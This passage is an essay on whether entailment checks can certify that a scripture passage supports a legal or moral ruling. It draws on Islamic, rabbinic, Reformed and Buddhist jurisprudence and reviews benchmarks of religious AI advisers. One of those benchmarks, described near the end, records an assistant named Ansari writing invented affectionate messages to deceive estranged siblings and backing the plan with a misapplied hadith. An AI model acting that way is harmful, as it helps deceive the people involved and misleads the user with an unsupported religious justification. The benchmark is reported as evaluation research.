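Quran 17:23 forbids people to say "uff", a small noise of annoyance, to their elderly parents. Jurists conclude that hitting them is also forbidden. *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem* (2016) treats this as an analogy, in which the word is banned because it hurts parents, and hitting is banned because it hurts them more. Many jurists instead regard the ban on hitting as part of what the phrase means. They say that anyone who understands Arabic grasps it immediately, without looking for the reason the word is banned.

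An entailment check could accept or reject the ruling "You must not hit your parents." It should pass by the typical reader's standard, but a strict annotator who adds no assumptions might reject it. A check that relies on shared words would find very few between the ruling and the passage.

Even here, knowing that one act is worse than the other is not enough to justify the inference. Medieval jurists imagined a king who orders his executioner to kill a captured rival but not to insult him. Nobody would conclude that the executioner must spare the man, although death is worse than an insult. We infer that hitting parents is forbidden because we understand that the verse is about honouring them.

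The Zahiri jurist Ibn Hazm, who lived in eleventh-century Spain, denied that the phrase about "uff" could show anything about hitting. He argued that if a witness saw one man beat another to death and testified that the killer said "uff" to him, everyone would call the witness a liar, so saying "uff" does not include hitting. He still held that people may not hit their parents, but he based the prohibition on the same verse's command to be kind to them. So even Ibn Hazm could accept the citation if a retrieval system returned the whole verse.

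Ibn Hazm's argument shows that the two acts are different, which his opponents never denied. They disagreed with him about whether one may follow a reason beyond the words. El-Tobgui, in *L'Épistémologie du qiyas et du ta'lil*, compares Ibn Hazm with a defender of analogy from the same century, Abu al-Husayn al-Basri, and asks what each man's arguments imply about whether God's acts have purposes. If God forbade "uff" to spare parents pain, and people can know this, it makes sense to forbid whatever causes them more pain. If nobody can know God's reasons unless God states them, the only safe course is to keep to the words.

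### The goring ox

The rabbis call an argument from the lesser to the greater a *kal va-chomer*, "light and heavy". A few of these arguments are strictly valid. *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences* (Abraham, Gabbay and Schild, 2009) gives the example of a man who uncovers a pit in the street and is liable for the harm it causes. A man who digs a pit must also be liable, because digging a pit includes opening it. Most rabbinic arguments of this kind are like the argument from saying "uff" to someone to hitting him, where the second act does not include the first. They compare how strict the law is in different cases, and the comparison can be wrong.

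The best-known dispute about the limits of such arguments concerns how much an owner owes when his ox gores on the victim's land. If an ox eats or tramples someone's goods in the street, its owner pays nothing, but if it does so on the victim's land, he pays in full. If an ox with no record of goring gores in the street, its owner pays half. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 25a-b* (2016) notes that the Torah does not mention goring on the victim's land, so the rabbis had to derive the payment.

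Rabbi Tarfon wanted the owner to pay in full. He argued that the law for eating and trampling is stricter on the victim's land than in the street, so the law for goring should be too. The Sages answered with the rule of *dayyo* ("it is enough"), which says that the conclusion of such an argument may equal its source but not exceed it. The source here is the half payment for goring in the street, so the owner pays half. If the damage comes to 200 zuz (silver coins), the owner would pay 200 under Rabbi Tarfon's ruling and 100 under the Sages' ruling.

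Rabbi Tarfon then rearranged the same facts. In the street, goring costs the owner more than trampling does. On the victim's land, trampling costs him the full amount, so goring must cost at least as much. Sion (2018), in *Logic in the Talmud*, notes that this version is harder to answer. The first argument raised a half payment to a full one, which requires the extra assumption that payment increases in proportion to liability. The second starts and ends with full payment, so it seems consistent with the Sages' rule. The Sages still gave the same reply. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 25* explains that the argument still depends on the half payment for goring in the street, which limits the conclusion to half payment.

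The Talmud finds the rule in the story of Miriam, whom God punishes for speaking against Moses. God says that if her father had spat in her face, she would hide in shame for seven days. A rebuke from God is worse than one from a father, so the rabbis reason that it should bring fourteen days of shame, but Miriam stays outside the camp for only seven.

Rabbi Tarfon accepted the rule in Miriam's case and rejected it only where it would leave the argument with nothing to prove. In his view, no text had yet set her exclusion at seven days, so the argument still established something after the rule cut it back to seven. But the Torah already set the half payment for goring, so an argument that ended at half would be pointless. The Sages replied that the seven days were in the text too, since God orders the camp to shut her out for that long. The two sides agreed on the method and on the rule that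 limits it, but one required twice the payment of the other.

Exodus 21:35, the verse behind the half payment, requires the owners of two oxen to sell the live one and divide the price. It does not mention whose land the oxen were on. A check given this verse would probably accept half payment and reject full payment. That result matches the accepted law, but the check would reach it without using either side's argument.

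### A kal va-chomer in a table

Abraham, Gabbay and Schild built a method that makes a fortiori arguments mechanical. Their main example is a Talmudic debate about betrothal, the legal bond that comes before marriage. Rav Huna says that the wedding canopy can create this bond. He reasons that money can betroth a woman even though it cannot complete a marriage. Completing a marriage is harder, and the canopy can do that, so it should certainly be able to betroth her.

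In the table, 1 means an act achieves a result and 0 means it does not. The first two columns show the original argument, and the third comes from an objection.

| | Marriage | Betrothal | Redeeming a tithe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Canopy** | 1 | ? | 0 |

Abraham and his colleagues try both digits in the empty cell and ask which gives the simpler explanation of the whole table. In the first two columns, a 1 allows a single kind of power to explain every entry. Betrothal needs one unit of it and marriage two, while money has one unit and the canopy has two. With a 0, money brings about betrothal but not marriage, and the canopy brings about marriage but not betrothal. A single scale can't explain this, because money and the canopy would each have to be stronger than the other. The table would need two separate powers, so they choose 1.

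The Talmud then objects that money can redeem a tithe, which the canopy can't do. An owner redeems a tithe by setting money aside in place of the produce, which is then free for ordinary use. With this third column, money is stronger in one respect and the canopy in another, so the table needs two powers whichever digit fills the gap. Neither explanation is simpler, so the argument fails. The canopy may still be able to betroth, but the comparison with money doesn't prove it.

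The method also explains why the Talmud almost always treats a single objection of this kind as fatal, even when another argument seems to be available. Rav Huna could have argued instead from the results, that betrothal is easier to achieve than marriage, and the fact about tithes does not contradict that. According to Abraham and his colleagues, this is the same argument as his original one, since both depend on explaining the same table.

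Counting powers does not settle every case. The Talmud next compares the canopy with sexual intercourse, which achieves both betrothal and marriage. One power explains that table whether the blank is filled with 1 or 0, so the method needs a tie-breaker. The tie-breaker favours 1, which requires only that the power be present or absent, over 0, which requires two strengths of it. The same tie-breaker would favour 0 in the three-column table, where the Talmud leaves the question open, so Rabbi Michael Abraham and his colleagues have to add further criteria. In a lecture on his website, Abraham extends the tables to the goring ox, with a third value for half payment and three possible fillings to compare.

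People must still choose the rows and columns, and an absurd argument can produce exactly the same table as the one about money and the canopy. A four-cornered garment needs ritual fringes but no mezuzah, the small scroll that Jews fix to a doorpost. The absurd argument concludes that a doorpost, which does need a mezuzah, must need fringes too. Abraham and his colleagues reply that the zeros in this table are not real data. The Torah never exempts garments from having a mezuzah, because the question doesn't arise, but nobody could tell that from the table alone.

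Rav Huna's argument stands after the Talmud combines money, intercourse and a written document and answers the objections to each. Even so, Maimonides' code lists only those three as ways to betroth a woman.

### A kid in its mother's milk

Judaism has several rules against mixing meat and milk, all connected with one short prohibition. Exodus 23:19 forbids cooking a young goat in its mother's milk, and the Torah repeats the sentence in Exodus 34 and Deuteronomy 14.

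| Verdict | Basis in halakha | Probable check result with Exodus 23:19 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not cook a young goat in its mother's milk." | The wording | Pass |
| "Do not eat beef cooked in cow's milk." | Derived from scripture | Fail |
| "Do not eat cold roast beef with cheese." | Rabbinic decree | Fail |
| "Do not eat chicken with cheese." | Rabbinic decree | Fail |

The rabbis derive the rule about beef from Genesis 38:17, which has "a kid of the goats". They reason that "kid" without that addition must include calves and lambs. They also assume that every repetition in the Torah has a purpose, so they read the three prohibitions as separate bans on cooking the mixture, eating it, and benefiting from it in any way, such as by selling it. A cheeseburger breaks biblical law on this reading, although the verse mentions neither cattle nor eating.

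Rabbi Akiva held that the Torah's ban on meat with milk does not cover birds, and Rabbi Yose the Galilean argued that a bird cannot be cooked in its mother's milk because its mother has none. In Rabbi Yose's town, people ate poultry with milk. The rabbis forbade the combination by decree, to keep people from going on to eat beef with milk. They also forbade eating meat with milk when the two had not been cooked together. Whether a rule is biblical law or a decree matters in cases of doubt, when rabbis are generally strict about the former and lenient about the latter.

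Whether a ban comes from the Torah or from the rabbis also affects what a model may write. Maimonides uses poultry as his example of how a court can break the biblical ban on adding to the Torah. A court adds to the Torah if it says the word "kid" includes birds, but not if it says the Torah allows poultry with milk and the rabbis forbid it. So "The Torah forbids eating chicken with cheese", citing Exodus 23:19, should fail an entailment check. "Halakha forbids eating chicken with cheese" is correct, and the verse is part of the reason, because the rabbis' decree protects the verse's law. A check would probably fail both sentences, so a developer could not use the result to decide which one to keep.

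### When scripture is silent

Sometimes no passage addresses anything like the case, and a tradition needs a default. In Islamic law, most jurists hold that things such as a new drink are lawful until there is evidence against them, while acts of worship such as a new daily prayer need positive support. In 1511 officials in Mecca banned coffee for a time, after a debate in which its opponents claimed that it intoxicated people. The opponents needed an argument like the one about wine because coffee was lawful by default.

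Many Reformed churches have held that a worship service may include only what scripture prescribes, while Lutherans and Anglicans generally allow what it does not forbid. The New Testament mentions singing but not organs, so Zwingli's Zurich silenced its organs and Lutheran churches kept theirs. Psalm 150 calls for strings and pipes, but defenders of the stricter rule reply that instruments belonged to the worship of the Temple, which has ended. They can also cite Hebrews 7:14, which argues from silence that the tribe of Judah had no priests because Moses said nothing about priests from that tribe. Given the New Testament passages on singing, an NLI model should label both "A church may use an organ" and "A church may not use an organ" neutral, although each is a sound ruling in some churches.

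Buddhist monastic law has a procedure for unlisted cases called the four great standards. If the Buddha neither allowed nor forbade something, monks compare it with what he did rule on. It is allowable if it fits with what he allowed and goes against what he forbade, and not allowable in the opposite case. For example, Theravada monks may not eat after noon but may drink fruit juice, though not juice made from grain. The traditional commentary classes large fruits such as watermelons and coconuts with grain, so monks may not drink their juice in the afternoon. This ruling depends on the commentary's choice of which resemblance counts, since nothing in the Buddha's words suggests that a watermelon is more like wheat than like a mango.

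Mimamsa, the Indian school devoted to interpreting the ritual commands of the Vedas, worked out general reading rules, some of which logicians have now formalized. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2017) turns several of them into axioms and applies them to an apparent conflict in the Vedas, which forbid harming any living being but prescribe a sacrifice, the Śyena, for a man who wants to kill his enemy. One of the rules is that a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever it necessarily involves:

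$$\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \wedge O(\varphi/\theta) \to O(\psi/\theta)$$

Here $O(\varphi/\theta)$ means that $\varphi$ is obligatory in circumstances $\theta$, and the box means "necessarily". If a man must offer a baked rice cake at the new moon, someone has to bake it, even if no line of the Vedas mentions baking. An ordinary reader would infer this, so an entailment check should pass it. The box also limits which duties follow from the rule. Supporting one's parents doesn't necessarily involve robbery, so the rule alone doesn't oblige a man to rob, even if he has no other way to support his parents.

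## One passage, several accepted rulings: the argument against certification

A developer could correct many of these errors one ruling at a time. Halakha has a single answer for the lost eye, which is monetary compensation, so a check trained on enough rabbinic examples might learn it. This won't work for a verse from which established schools draw different rulings, because there is no single right result for the check to learn. Two examples are the Quran's verses on how long a divorced woman waits before she may remarry and on how people wash before prayer.

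### Three quru'

Quran 2:228 tells divorced women to wait for three *quru'*. DarulIftaBirmingham's *What does the word Quruu refer to in Surah Baqarah*, an answer based on Hanafi law, explains that the word can mean either a menstrual period or the time between two periods. The Hanafi and Hanbali schools count the periods, while the Shafi'i and Maliki schools and the Twelver Shi'a count the intervals.

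Suppose a man divorces his wife on 1 March, between two periods. Her next three periods begin on 10 March, 7 April and 5 May and last six days each. Jurists who count the intervals between periods include the one in which the divorce took place, so her wait ends when her third period begins on 5 May. In *Muwatta Malik*, an early collection of law from Medina, two of the city's jurists rule that a woman who begins her third period is free to marry again. Jurists who count the periods themselves make her wait until the third one ends on 10 May. On 7 May she is free to marry another man if intervals are counted, but if periods are counted she is still in her waiting period, when her husband can usually take her back.

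Al-Shāfiʿī, the ninth-century founder of the Shafi'i school, gives the reasons on both sides in *The Epistle on Legal Theory* (2015 English edition). In his reconstruction, the case for counting periods begins with the idea that *quru'* are markers of time. A period is shorter than an interval, so it makes a better marker, as the new moon marks off a month. Its supporters could also cite the Prophet's order that women captured at Awtas complete one menstrual period before their captors slept with them, to show that they weren't pregnant. If one period serves this purpose for a captive, three can serve it for a free woman. Later Hanafis added that if intervals are counted instead, the woman divorced on 1 March waits for two whole intervals and nine days of a third, which isn't really three.

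Al-Shāfiʿī counts the intervals between periods, mainly because of another hadith. Ibn Umar had divorced his wife during her period. The Prophet told him to take her back and divorce her once she was pure, since that was the waiting period God had commanded. Al-Shāfiʿī infers that the waiting period consists of times of purity. He also connects *quru'* with retention, because the womb retains blood between periods. As for pregnancy, he replies that one period would rule it out, so a wait of three must have some further purpose.

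He also has a practical objection. His opponents required the woman to wash after her third period before she could remarry, so a woman who put off washing for a year couldn't remarry during that year. Hanafi law avoids this by ending the wait once the time for a prayer has passed, whether or not she has washed.

A typical reader of the verse knows neither hadith and has no theory about the purpose of the wait. The reader cannot solve the problem by accepting both counts, either. In *Science of the Principles of Jurisprudence*, a twentieth-century Egyptian textbook, Khallaf insists that God meant only one of the two senses, so a woman may not choose whichever count she prefers.

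### Washing or wiping the feet

The disagreement over Quran 5:6 begins with one vowel. The verse tells believers to wash their faces and hands before prayer and wipe their heads, then adds "and your feet to the ankles". Early written copies of the Quran recorded the consonants but not the short vowels, and reciters passed down two vocalizations of "your feet", *arjulakum* and *arjulikum*. The vowel marks grammatical case, so "feet" seems to go with "faces" and "hands" as an object of "wash" in the first reading, and with "heads", which believers wipe, in the second.

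Sunnis wash their feet and Twelver Shi'a wipe them. In *Analisis Qira'at Ayat Thaharah dalam Tafsir At-Thabari*, a study of a classical Quran commentary, Iqbal (2025) attributes the two rulings to the two vocalizations. But the vowel can't be the whole explanation, because each side can reconcile both vocalizations with its own ruling. According to the *Qira'at* notes in an online edition of the Quran, some Sunni scholars hold that the Arabic verb for "wipe" can also mean "wash". Others accept that the verse requires wiping and base the duty to wash on the Prophet's guidance. Richardson, a Sunni teacher, takes the wiping to apply to people wearing footwear. Shi'i scholars explain the vocalization with *a* by treating "feet" as a second object of "wipe", which Arabic grammar also allows.

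WikiShia's *Al-Wudu' Verse* argues that nobody who sees a man wash his feet would say he had wiped them. If the two verbs were interchangeable, it adds, people could also wash their heads instead of wiping them, which Sunnis reject. This is a good argument against treating the verbs as interchangeable, but it doesn't affect Sunnis who rely on the Prophet's guidance.

Al-Shāfiʿī needs another premise about what that guidance covers. Because the Prophet sometimes wiped his footwear instead of washing his feet, al-Shāfiʿī concludes that the duty to wash applies to people who aren't wearing footwear they put on while ritually pure. He refuses to extend the exception to turbans, veils or gloves, because he doesn't allow analogies from a special dispensation. He also denies that the exception contradicts the verse, since he holds that the Prophet's practice never contradicts the Quran.

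Mustafa Khattab's English translation, printed beside those notes, reads "wipe your heads, and wash your feet". The Arabic does not repeat the verb "wash" before "your feet". An entailment check run on this translation would very probably pass the Sunni ruling and fail the Shi'i one, but only because the translator had already chosen between them.

### The argument in six steps

Let $p$ be a passage, $v$ a verdict and $M$ a set of interpretive premises that some established school accepts. The result of the check, $c(p,v)$, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Support, $S(p,v,M)$, is 1 if the premises in $M$ lead from $p$ to $v$ and 0 otherwise.

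1. The result of the check depends only on the passage and the verdict, read with ordinary background knowledge: $c(p,v)$.
2. Support depends on the passage, the verdict and a set of interpretive premises: $S(p,v,M)$.
3. For some passage and verdict, two accepted sets give different answers: $S(p,v,M_1)=1$ and $S(p,v,M_2)=0$.
4. So the check is wrong about that pair under one of the two sets, because $c(p,v)$ cannot be both 1 and 0.
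5. The check passes at least one such pair.
6. So a pass does not guarantee support, and the check does not certify.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises. For the waiting period, let $p$ be Quran 2:228 and $v$ be "A divorced woman may not remarry until her third menstrual period has ended." The Hanafi premises lead from the verse to this verdict. The Shafi'i premises don't, since under them she may remarry once her third menstrual period begins.

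| Result of the check | For a Hanafi | For a Shafi'i |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, $c(p,v)=1$ | Correct | False pass |
| Fail, $c(p,v)=0$ | False fail | Correct |

Any result the check gives is wrong for somebody. If a developer changes it to agree with the Shafi'i ruling, it contradicts the Hanafi one, so making the check more accurate can't solve the problem.

The argument needs premise 5 because a check that failed every disputed verdict would never wrongly pass one. Whether a real check passes this verdict probably depends on the translation. Abdullah Yusuf Ali's has "three monthly periods", which most readers will take to mean menstruation, so a check against it would probably pass the verdict. The translation of al-Shāfiʿī has "three menstrual cycles", which could make a careful check's result inconclusive.

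Someone could deliberately try to build the cautious check, which would pass a verdict only if every accepted set of premises supported it. The argument doesn't rule this out, and such a check would certify. But it would have to include the premises every school accepts, so it would no longer measure what a typical reader infers. Hanafi and Shafi'i readers would also both get the result that the verse doesn't support the ruling their own school teaches.

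### Can a better check escape the argument?

Premise 1 describes how a benchmark like ALCE works, since its function $\phi$ takes only a text and a hypothesis. A language model used as a judge may have learned in training that the schools disagree, but it can't apply the right school's premises unless its input includes the user's school. Its answers may also vary between runs, but that variation won't depend on the user's school.

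An answer can avoid part of the problem by naming the school. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Mouhoub (2026) recommends that systems distinguish direct textual evidence from jurists' inferences and make clear whether an answer follows one school, a majority view or a modern fatwa body. But a check that has only the verse can't confirm a sentence that begins "Under Shafi'i law". (A check that also receives the school's premises is no longer a function of passage and verdict alone.)

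A critic of premise 2 could reserve the word "support" for what a passage conveys by itself. On that definition the verse supports neither count, and a check that failed both would be right. That definition is consistent, but it doesn't help the woman who wants to know whether she can marry on 7 May. Her school's ruling has a proper basis in the Quran, and that is what she is asking about.

Premise 3 needs only one example, but there are many. *Sacred or Synthetic* built its dataset from 120 questions, with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools. One question is about funeral prayers for a person whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet prayed this way for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia. According to *Sacred or Synthetic*, the Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet alone, so other Muslims shouldn't do it. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools reply that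 anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it, so they prescribe the prayer. Both sides accept the same report but disagree about who has the burden of proof.

Labels from trained jurists would help with the lost-eye case, because competent halakhists agree on it. For the waiting period, equally competent Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists will label the same pair differently. If the developer hires three Hanafis and two Shafi'is and takes the majority label, the check will follow Hanafi law because of a hiring decision. If the developer hires only Hanafis, the check may work well for Hanafi users, but the developer has then chosen $M$ and built it into the labels. Shafi'i users would need a separate check.

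### What if one reading is simply correct?

Many believers will object that accepting a disagreement doesn't make both sides right. They will say that God meant either periods or intervals, and that a school that chose the wrong one is mistaken, however respected it is. If $M^*$ is the correct set of premises, real support is $S(p,v,M^*)$. Since $M^*$ is fixed, this depends only on the passage and the verdict, so a check could in principle get every case right.

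Al-Shāfiʿī also believed there was a right answer. He compares legal reasoning to finding the direction of the Kaaba in Mecca when it is out of sight. Two scholars on a road disagree about where it lies, so at least one of them is wrong. If they waited for certainty, they would never pray, so each should pray in the direction his own evidence indicates. Al-Shāfiʿī concludes that where no explicit text settles a question, people are responsible only for the truth as they perceive it.

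The objection shows that a perfect two-input check is possible, but not how to build or recognise one. To know whether a check had found $M^*$, a developer would first have to settle a dispute that jurists haven't settled in more than a thousand years. Until then, no one could rely on the check's result as a guarantee, even if it were correct. A check that followed the typical reader of an English translation, for example, would be right about *quru'* only by luck.

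### Plain passages

Many passages are much clearer than these two. Al-Shāfiʿī forbids disagreement about texts that God has made explicit and allows it only where a text is open to interpretation or a jurist has to reason by analogy. He quotes Quran 65:4, "For pregnant women, the period shall be until they give birth." Suppose a model cites this verse for "A pregnant woman whose husband divorces her must wait until she gives birth." The Sunni schools all accept that ruling, which restates the verse. Every accepted Sunni set of premises gives the same answer, so premise 3 is false for this pair and the argument doesn't apply to it.

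Where all accepted methods agree and the verdict restates the passage, a passed entailment check is good evidence that the passage supports the verdict. The result can still be wrong, since these checks make errors on ordinary text, but there is no special reason to distrust it.

It is harder to know when a passage is plain in this sense. The same verse, Quran 65:4, seems just as clear that a pregnant widow may remarry after she gives birth, but 2:234 tells widows to wait four months and ten days. One of the Prophet's companions held that she must satisfy both rules, while another said that she could marry once she had given birth, even if her husband was still on his funeral bier. Sunni law follows a hadith in which the Prophet told Subay'a, who had given birth a few nights after her husband died, that she could marry. Shi'i law requires whichever wait is longer. A check given only 65:4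 would probably pass "A pregnant widow may remarry after she gives birth", which is correct for a Sunni but a false pass for a Twelver Shi'i.

### "Good and necessary consequence"

Some traditions seem to be exceptions to the argument because their own standard is inference from scripture. If they add only valid reasoning to the text, $M$ contains only logic, and a good enough entailment check would measure support.

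The best-known standard of this kind comes from the Westminster Assembly, which the English Parliament called in the 1640s to reform the church. The Assembly wrote in its Confession that everything necessary for faith and life is either explicit in scripture or "by good and necessary consequence may be deduced from Scripture". The Scottish Parliament made the Confession law in the *Confession of Faith Ratification Act 1690*. In *Good And Necessary Consequence In The Westminster Confession*, Williams (2015) explains that the Assembly was taking a position in a lively dispute over whether Christians could rely on such deductions at all. Williams compares the phrase to a logician's definition of a sound argument, with "good" requiring true premises and "necessary" requiring that the conclusion follow from them.

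George Gillespie, a Scottish minister at the Assembly, wrote its most systematic defence, a chapter that the blog Purely Presbyterian reprints in *Are Only Explicit Scripture Proofs Valid* (2017). He argues that people often fail to foresee what follows from their words, but an infinitely wise God foresees all of it, so whatever necessarily follows from God's word must be God's will. Gillespie also notes that no text expressly admits women to the Lord's Supper, and that those who demand explicit texts use inferences themselves to defend their own doctrines. His appeal to English law is less convincing. He praises the treason case that prosecutors built against the Earl of Strafford by combining several laws, but they abandoned the trial and Parliament condemned Strafford by a special act.

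Gillespie's standard is stricter than textual entailment in that he accepts only consequences that are certain, not ones a typical reader would judge "most likely true". Agreement with scripture isn't enough for him, since a different conclusion might agree with it equally well. His standard is looser in that he refuses to limit proofs to inferences that no reasonable person disputes, because the church would then have to give up the Trinity. He means "what is, not … what is thought to be a necessary consequence", and he adds that in spiritual matters only reason that has submitted to Christ will accept such conclusions. Annotators who follow the RTE instructions don't have to meet that condition.

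His leading example would probably fail an entailment check. In Matthew 22, Jesus proves the resurrection from Exodus 3:6, where God says, "I am the God of Abraham". God says this long after Abraham's death, and God is not the God of the dead but of the living, so Abraham must live. A typical reader of Exodus would conclude only that Moses is hearing the God his ancestors worshipped. Jesus adds the premise about the dead and the living. Even with that premise, the argument shows only that Abraham is alive in some way, and the resurrection of the body requires a further step. Christians have good reason to accept these steps, since they trust Jesus, but the cited verse doesn't contain them.

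Gillespie's examples from the marriage laws also have a hidden premise. Leviticus 18 forbids a man to approach his uncle's wife, and Gillespie infers that a woman may not marry her aunt's former husband. He assumes that an uncle and niece are exactly as close as an aunt and nephew. But rabbinic law forbids a man to marry his aunt and allows him to marry his niece, so the rabbis don't accept that the rules are symmetrical.

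A modern moral verdict also needs such premises. Williams argues that murder is a sin, that children in the womb are human beings, and that killing them is therefore a sin. The reasoning is valid if "murder" includes the killing of any human being in the womb. The first premise comes from Exodus 20:13 and the second from Psalm 139:13–16, where a poet praises God for knitting him together in his mother's womb. To use the psalm in an argument about murder, a reader has to decide that it describes the status of every unborn child, and not only God's care for the poet before his birth. Other passages affect that decision. In one, two verses before "eye for eye", a man who strikes a pregnant woman so that "her fruit depart" pays a fine if no further harm follows. The rabbis take the phrase to mean a miscarriage, and so hold that causing one isn't murder, while many Christian opponents of abortion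 take it to mean a premature birth that the child survives.

People who accept the Westminster standard also disagree about how far it reaches. The Presbyterians inferred infant baptism from God's covenant with Abraham, which included the circumcision of infants. They needed the premise that baptism has replaced circumcision within one continuing covenant, which Baptists deny. When English Baptists adapted the Confession in 1677, they replaced the phrase about consequences with "necessarily contained in the Holy Scripture". In *"Good and Necessary Consequence" (WCF) or "Necessarily Contained in" (2LCF)*, Gonzales (2021) compares three explanations of the change:

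- Baptists were rejecting inference altogether. Gonzales considers this very unlikely, because they contrasted "necessarily contained" with "expressly set down".
- They were tightening the rule, and in particular excluding inference as a basis for sacraments, which need a direct command.
- They meant the same thing in slightly different words.

Gonzales, a Baptist, prefers the last explanation. He points out that Christians also need inference to justify keeping the sabbath on Sunday, and he rejects infant baptism as a bad and unnecessary inference. If he is right, the two churches share a standard but reach opposite verdicts. A check given the passage on the covenant with Abraham would probably fail the claim "Churches should baptise infants". That result is correct for a Baptist but a false fail for a Presbyterian, so premise 3 holds even here.

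The Assembly also voted on rules of reading. In May 1646 it resolved that some examples in scripture show God's will even without a recorded command. From the New Testament, it accepted the practices of the apostles and their churches where scripture doesn't disapprove of them and the reason for them still applies. The Presbyterians needed such a premise because they wanted scriptural authority for their form of church government. Decades earlier, the Anglican theologian Richard Hooker had argued that scripture leaves many such matters to the church's discretion, and had challenged the Puritans to produce a single necessary deduction for their own system.

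Williams answers the charge that deduction is subjective by observing that explicit statements need interpretation too. This is a fair defence of the Assembly, but in making it Williams concedes premise 2. The Assembly's standard is itself another interpretive premise. The Assembly defended it by citing inferences that Jesus and the apostles drew, but a critic can accept those inferences without granting that ordinary readers' inferences have the same authority. The Socinian writer Nicolaides conceded that such inferences could be as certain as explicit texts but denied that they were equally necessary for salvation. Catholics reject the Confession's claim that tradition may add nothing to scripture.

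### The Zahiris and the apparent meaning

The Zahiris, the Sunni school that rejects analogy, seem even better suited to an entailment check. Their name comes from *zahir*, the apparent meaning of a text, which they follow in the Quran and reliable hadiths. One hadith forbids unequal exchanges of gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt for more of the same kind. Most schools extend the rule to rice, although they disagree about the effective cause. The Zahiris apply it only to the six goods named. A check given this hadith would very probably fail the claim "A Muslim may not trade one sack of rice for two", which would be correct for a Zahiri but a false fail for the schools that extend the rule.

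But Zahiris also need premises that a typical reader doesn't supply. Quran 2:282 tells believers to write down a fixed-term debt. Ibn Hazm, the Zahiri who denied that the verse about "uff" covers hitting, held that every command creates a duty unless a text shows otherwise. On his view, a Muslim must therefore write down such a loan. Most jurists read the command as good advice, partly because the next verse allows people to trust each other. A check would probably pass "A Muslim must write down a fixed-term loan", which is a false pass under their reading.

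Even for a Zahiri, the apparent meaning of one verse does not settle the law. Ibn Hazm held that Quran 5:6 orders people to *wipe* their feet, whichever vowel they recite in the word for "feet". But he required them to wash, because he believed that a hadith had replaced that part of the verse. A check that correctly applied his reading of the verse would pass "Wipe your feet before prayer", which contradicts his ruling.

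Other jurists often begin from the apparent meaning too, but they reject the Zahiri standard. Al-Shāfiʿī keeps to the apparent meaning unless the Quran, the Prophet's practice or a consensus indicates another, but he also requires analogy where no text gives a rule. He cites the Quran's penalty for killing game on pilgrimage, which is livestock "like" the animal killed, as two just men decide. The Prophet's companions matched a gazelle with a goat and a hare with a lamb. For al-Shāfiʿī, this shows that God expects people to judge resemblances. A Zahiri can answer that God gave this permission only for game. Both sides also cite Quran 16:89, where God describes the Book as making everything clear. Zahiris conclude that nobody needs analogy, while al-Shāfiʿī concludes that the Book must contain indications for new cases, which jurists find by analogy.

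## What evaluations of religious AI systems measure

The results given so far for entailment checks on scripture are predictions from the wording, not measurements. Several research groups have tested language models on religious questions, mostly Islamic ones. Most of these tests score things like whether a quotation is accurate or whether an answer matches a reference answer, not whether the cited text supports the answer. A model could do well on all of them and still cite a verse that doesn't support its verdict.

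### Accurate quotations

A verse can't support anything if a language model has invented it. Models sometimes misquote the Quran or attribute made-up sayings to the Prophet. IslamicEval 2025, a competition in which research teams work on the same data, tests how well systems catch such errors. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) report in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* that the competition provided 1,506 annotated answers.

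Every team in the competition had to label every quotation, however unsure its system was. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added a way to decline. They collected seven sets of model outputs, measured how much these disagreed about each quotation, and gave no label when the disagreement was high. On development data for one of the subtasks, the system reached 94% accuracy on the quotations it labelled when it declined 44% of them, which it would leave to a person. It exceeded the leaderboard score that the researchers used for reference after declining only 14%, but the two scores come from different data because the test labels aren't public.

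Checking quotations is useful because a believer may well act on a fabricated verse. But an accurate quotation of Exodus 21:24 passes this kind of test no matter what conclusion the model generates from it.

### Scripture as a signal

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested eight AI systems as advisers to Muslims. Its 140 everyday dilemmas are based on *Riyad al-Salihin*, al-Nawawi's thirteenth-century collection of verses and hadiths about virtue. In one, a user wants help exposing a coworker who takes credit for his work. After the system's first answer, the user pushes back, for example with flattery or a misquoted ruling. Two AI judges then rate the advice out of five against the texts in the relevant chapter. The judges gave the same rating 66% of the time.

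Kadous and Olsen also recorded how often the first answer cited the Quran or a hadith. When the dilemma was not specifically Islamic and the user did not mention a religion, the seven general models did so in 0–4% of cases, while Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, did so in 97%. When the user claimed to be a practising Muslim, the general models' rates on the same dilemmas rose to between 64% and 98%. The researchers detected only whether a citation was present, not whether it was authentic or apt. A model whose rate rises from 3% to 98% therefore produces many more citations that could be false passes.

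One of Kadous and Olsen's cases does concern aptness. A user wants to reconcile two estranged siblings by telling each affectionate things that the other never said. Ansari found the Prophet's permission for well-meant untruths that make peace between people, praised the plan and wrote the invented messages. The judges gave this response the lowest rating, and Kadous and Olsen describe it as a real proof text, confidently misapplied. An entailment check would probably pass Ansari's advice, because in the best-known version of the hadith, someone who makes peace by passing on good words is not a liar.

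This pass would not obviously be false, though. In his commentary on *Sahih Muslim*, al-Nawawi reports that jurists disagreed about the dispensation. Some let the peacemaker say things that never happened, while others, including al-Tabari, allowed only ambiguous wording that is literally true. On the first view, the hadith supports what Ansari did. Kadous and Olsen chose al-Nawawi's collection partly to avoid live disputes, but this scenario seems to have led them into one. They acknowledge that scholars have yet to review the scenarios formally.

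A Christian benchmark instead treats a reference to scripture as a sign that an answer fits a Christian outlook. The reference doesn't have to prove the advice, and an answer can score well without any citation. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions about matters such as money, friendship and faith to 20 models. AI judges scored the answers by general criteria of human flourishing and by explicitly Christian ones. Under the Christian criteria, the average score fell from 78 to 61 out of 100, and the score on faith fell from 79 to 48.

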